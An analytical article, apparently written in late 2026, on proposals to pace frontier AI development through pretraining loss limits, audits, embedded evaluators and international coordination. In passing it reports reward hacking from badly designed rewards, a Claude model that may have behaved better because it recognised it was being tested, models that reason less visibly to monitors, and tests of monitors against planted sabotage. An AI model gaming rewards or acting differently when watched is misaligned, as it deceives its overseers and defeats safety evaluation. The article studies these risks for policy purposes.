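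On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

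The Accord creates a moral obligation that carries no fine, but people can remind companies of it. Sam Altman invoked it in November, when he presented OpenAI's loss figures as a step towards the safety standards that the Accord's signatories had agreed to set. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Altman and others' reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added that it had shared more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too.

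In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced models and set speed limits against full recursive self-improvement. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks and moved effort into alignment research and protecting its models' weights from theft. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve with his objections to relying on loss as a limit.

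In this case, one company's disclosure led its closest rival to disclose too. That is encouraging, but a company gives up much less by publishing a chart than by holding back a model.

### How a shared limit would work

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a measure, choose a level, and commit not to train a model past that level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They could then set a new limit and milestone.

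The level of the limit is hard to choose when progress changes speed, because a limit meant to give safety researchers a year might give them only a few weeks. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November (lower is better). If the limit were 0.70, OpenAI would reach it in about two and a half months at the pace it has kept up since February, when its loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. At its earlier pace, it would have needed nearly a year and a half.

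A vague milestone, such as "better monitoring", would also weaken the limit, because a company in a hurry could announce that it had done enough. A test with a clear pass mark would be harder to get around. For example, developers might agree that a monitor must catch 99 of 100 sabotage attempts planted by evaluators.

Each developer then needs to know what the others are doing. Suppose OpenAI reaches the limit and stops while Anthropic is four weeks behind. If OpenAI can't see Anthropic's progress, it has to decide whether to trust a rival that could pass it within weeks. Both companies currently keep models that are better than anything they sell, so OpenAI might not learn of a breach until Anthropic released the new model. A company that expects to find out so late has a reason to go past the limit first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms can keep each other to a safe pace only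 if they notice a violation soon enough.

Loss has an advantage here because a developer can measure it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and long before release. Regular reports of loss could reveal a breach while other developers still had time to respond. The charts OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't yet do this, because each company chose when to publish and neither chart shows rivals what the company will train next month.

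The same reports could do harm if the companies had not yet agreed to hold back, because in the race models, rivals that learn they are close may cut their precautions. Agreeing on the limit before regular reports begin would be safer than publishing the figures and hoping for an agreement.

### Is loss a good measure?

Pachocki argues for using loss as a measure because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also warn developers of new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Loss is hard to compare between companies, gives little information about which dangerous tasks a model can do, leaves out progress after pretraining, and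 has an unknown minimum.

Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra a loss of 0.761, but the companies use different test data and units, so the lower number doesn't mean Claude is the better predictor. Even if two models predicted the same page of text equally well, their numbers could differ because companies cut text into tokens in different ways and usually report the average loss per token. For example, if one company cuts a page into 1,300 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 1,170. If another company cuts the page into 1,170 longer tokens and its model has the same total loss, its average is 1.00.

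Larsen and colleagues think this is easy to solve, because a third party could test every company's models on the same dataset. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text, not the number of tokens, would fix the problem in the example. Until someone does this, the curves show how fast each company's pretraining is improving, but not which company is ahead.

Anthropic's progress has clearly accelerated, but much less than OpenAI's. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025, and by about 0.024 a year from then until Fable 5.2. From April 2026 to the best unreleased model in November, the rate was about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times the original rate. If AI-driven research were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold change, one might expect a change closer to that size at Anthropic, which also uses AI for much of its research.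 The difference fits gw's suggestion that OpenAI was working through a backlog of unused research. It doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's test data consist of its own code, and loss on code may fall at a different rate from loss on other text.

A single company's curve may also contain errors. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for GPT-4o's new method of splitting text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

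### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan uses OpenAI's own models to show how much that can be, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

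GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses, but their scores differ by 22 points. Anthropic's best unreleased models took three months to gain half that, even at their fast pace in the autumn of 2026. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most.

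More worryingly, Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning and similar methods could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then most likely build smarter ones without any company exceeding the limit.

A limit on pretraining might even push companies towards a riskier way of making progress, because a company that couldn't train a better base model would have a reason to apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller one. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same later training, using an automated test of misaligned behaviour where lower scores are better. From the smallest model to the largest (Fable 5.2), the scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67,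 so stronger pretraining seems to have helped.

This evidence is thin, as Kaplan concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

There is also a good argument for OpenAI's side. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing anything out, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that better pretraining also produces better monitors. Whether a limit on pretraining would make AI safer depends heavily on which effect is larger, and nobody has shown that yet.

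### Gaming the measure

Companies usually want their models to do well on benchmarks, but under a limit they would want them to look weak. Loss is easy to manipulate in this way because it depends on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero and so never uses it. Its loss would become infinite the first time a Z appeared in the test, so it would satisfy any limit.

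An auditor would spot that trick at once. Other tricks would be harder to judge, because a company could have a sound technical reason for changing the last stage of pretraining or training its model to predict several tokens at a time. Kaplan points out that a worse loss does a company almost no harm, since customers don't choose models by their loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, it would have to make a worse product or cheat on the tests. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give models that look suspicious a short extra round of training to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

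Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for finished models. He would also test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. A mix of measures is harder to game, but it gives companies more to disagree about. If a model is over the limit on one measure and under it on another, somebody has to decide whether the company may continue.

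Computing power is easier to count, and lawmakers in California and New York have already used it. Their safety laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, so a law meant for the most advanced AI can miss some of it. Since June, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25.

### Progress behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal but think others would be better. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using. These unused methods would build up into what they call an *overhang*. A company that broke the agreement could then apply them all at once, and so could every company if they lifted the limit together.

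Suppose a limit freezes the abilities of every company's models for six months while research continues at full speed. A company that then breaks the limit could gain up to six months of progress in one training run. At the rate at which time horizons have been growing, its new model would handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rivals' models could. The rivals would have unused methods too, but they would stay that far behind until they finished their own training runs, which we assume take three months. Even if the companies were only four weeks apart before the limit, the one that broke it would then be months ahead.

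A loss limit would lead to somewhat less buildup than this, because companies could still use what they learned about reinforcement learning. But the methods could also leak, and a thief not bound by the limit could use them immediately while the company that invented them still had to wait.

Larsen and colleagues say an overhang makes the limit useless only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. If research continued at full speed and companies used all of it on the day the limit ended, capabilities would jump abruptly back to their old path after six months of weaker AI. If companies had moved enough researchers to safety work to halve the pace of research, three months of the six-month delay would be permanent. Lifting the limit in stages would make the jump smaller.

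They would much prefer a limit that also slowed research on training methods. Such a limit is harder to check, because a training run uses a data centre for weeks, while one person may come up with an idea in an afternoon. Other ways of slowing down have a similar problem, since a company that moves computing power from research to safety can move it back.

Amodei has suggested that companies wait a fixed number of days before using a new internal model for AI research, which targets the feedback loop directly. Anthropic's last three unreleased models date from August, September and November, so a wait of a few days would hardly matter, while a wait of a month would leave its researchers using the previous model much of the time. A company that broke this rule would immediately have a better research tool than its rivals, and outsiders would find the breach very hard to notice.

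### Who would check?

Outsiders can't see an unreleased model, so checking any of these limits requires someone inside the company. Embedded evaluators could watch for unreported training runs, check that the company measured its models properly, and see which model its researchers were using. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. In his post, Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit, which Larsen and colleagues consider a gap.

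Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and backs the requirement with large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators on the same pay would depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on its client Enron. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who calls METR too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and notes that Anthropic can take away any power METR has there.

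METR's work in the autumn partly answers this concern. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, which suggests that it is independent. But it needed eleven weeks and about two and a half full-time people to answer one question about one company. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power, one of the three things it had offered to measure in September.

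Checking a limit could be easier than measuring an acceleration. The evaluator only has to say whether the company is above or below a number, so it can report the result without revealing a training method. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's October assessment, and that would include a breach of a limit. An evaluator would need an explicit right to report a breach, and preferably a regulator to report it to.

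### Antitrust law and missing developers

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. If the leading companies agreed not to train better models, a court might treat them as a cartel denying customers a better product. In Kaplan's account of Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt the limits individually. Separate promises are probably safer in court, but a company can withdraw its promise at any time. If a government set the limit by law, the companies would not need an agreement.

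So far only OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves. Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord but have not published any, and no Chinese developer signed. If only two companies observed a limit, the others would have time to catch up and little reason to join.

Competition from China limits how much time the American companies can gain by slowing down on their own. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, the average American lead, and slows to half speed while the follower keeps its old pace. The follower catches up after 14 months, when the leader is seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after seven months, and the leader's progress has again been delayed by seven months. However much the leader slows down, it can delay its own progress only by the length of its lead before it loses first place.

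Amodei hopes for a year or two, which is longer than a seven-month lead allows. He wants to make up the difference with export controls on chips and perhaps, in time, an agreement with Beijing. If the controls cut the follower's pace by a quarter, a leader at half speed would gain 14 months before the follower caught up. A follower that depends on copying might slow down anyway, because a slower leader gives it less to copy. If Parrack's estimate is right that the American company's research goes 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese developer working alone would barely gain on a leader at half speed. The plan is therefore more plausible if companies also prevent leaks, and the unused methods that accumulate under a limit would be an obvious target for theft.

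Governments have taken a small step towards an agreement. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn about accidents, but neither can use it to check how far the other's AI has advanced.

### Should the leader set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they got in its way. He doesn't want the industry to design its own rules.

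Whether slowing down helps the leader depends on the kind of limit. If every company may improve only so fast, the leader stays in front. Amodei's September plan mentions limits like this, so Karpf has reason to be suspicious. If instead nobody may go beyond a certain *level*, the leader has to wait there while the others catch up. The loss limit that Pachocki proposed would cap the level, and it would set the leader back most.

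Amodei has also moved some way towards his critics by asking for a law as well as voluntary promises. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants American states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. Neither position obviously favours Anthropic.

Mowshowitz objects instead to Anthropic's reason for racing. Amodei says that a leading company can pull others towards good practice, in a "race to the top", but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore competes to build better AI so that it can lead others to be more careful. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify this, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. This objection is hard to answer while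 the leaders are only weeks apart. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's loss figures in under two weeks, without anyone needing to know which company was ahead.

### Has anyone slowed down?

No developer has measurably slowed. On 5 November, amid calls for slower progress, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days later. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly also trying to raise at least $30 billion.

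The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models weakly suggest that progress slowed. They rose by 6 points from August to September, but by only 4.5 over the next two months. This difference could easily be chance, since there are only three models and no exact dates. Even the slower rate, a little over two points a month, is above the 1.8 points a month that Anthropic's released models gained between February 2025 and June 2026.

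The postponed training run is the first sacrifice any leading company has made in the name of pacing. If it delays the next model by six weeks, Anthropic will lose about five points at its recent pace, more than its three-point lead over OpenAI's best public model. The actual loss may be smaller, since its researchers can spend those weeks finding better training methods and doing more reinforcement learning on existing models. Confirming that the delay was real would require comparing the run's start date with Anthropic's original schedule, which an embedded evaluator could do but OpenAI can't.
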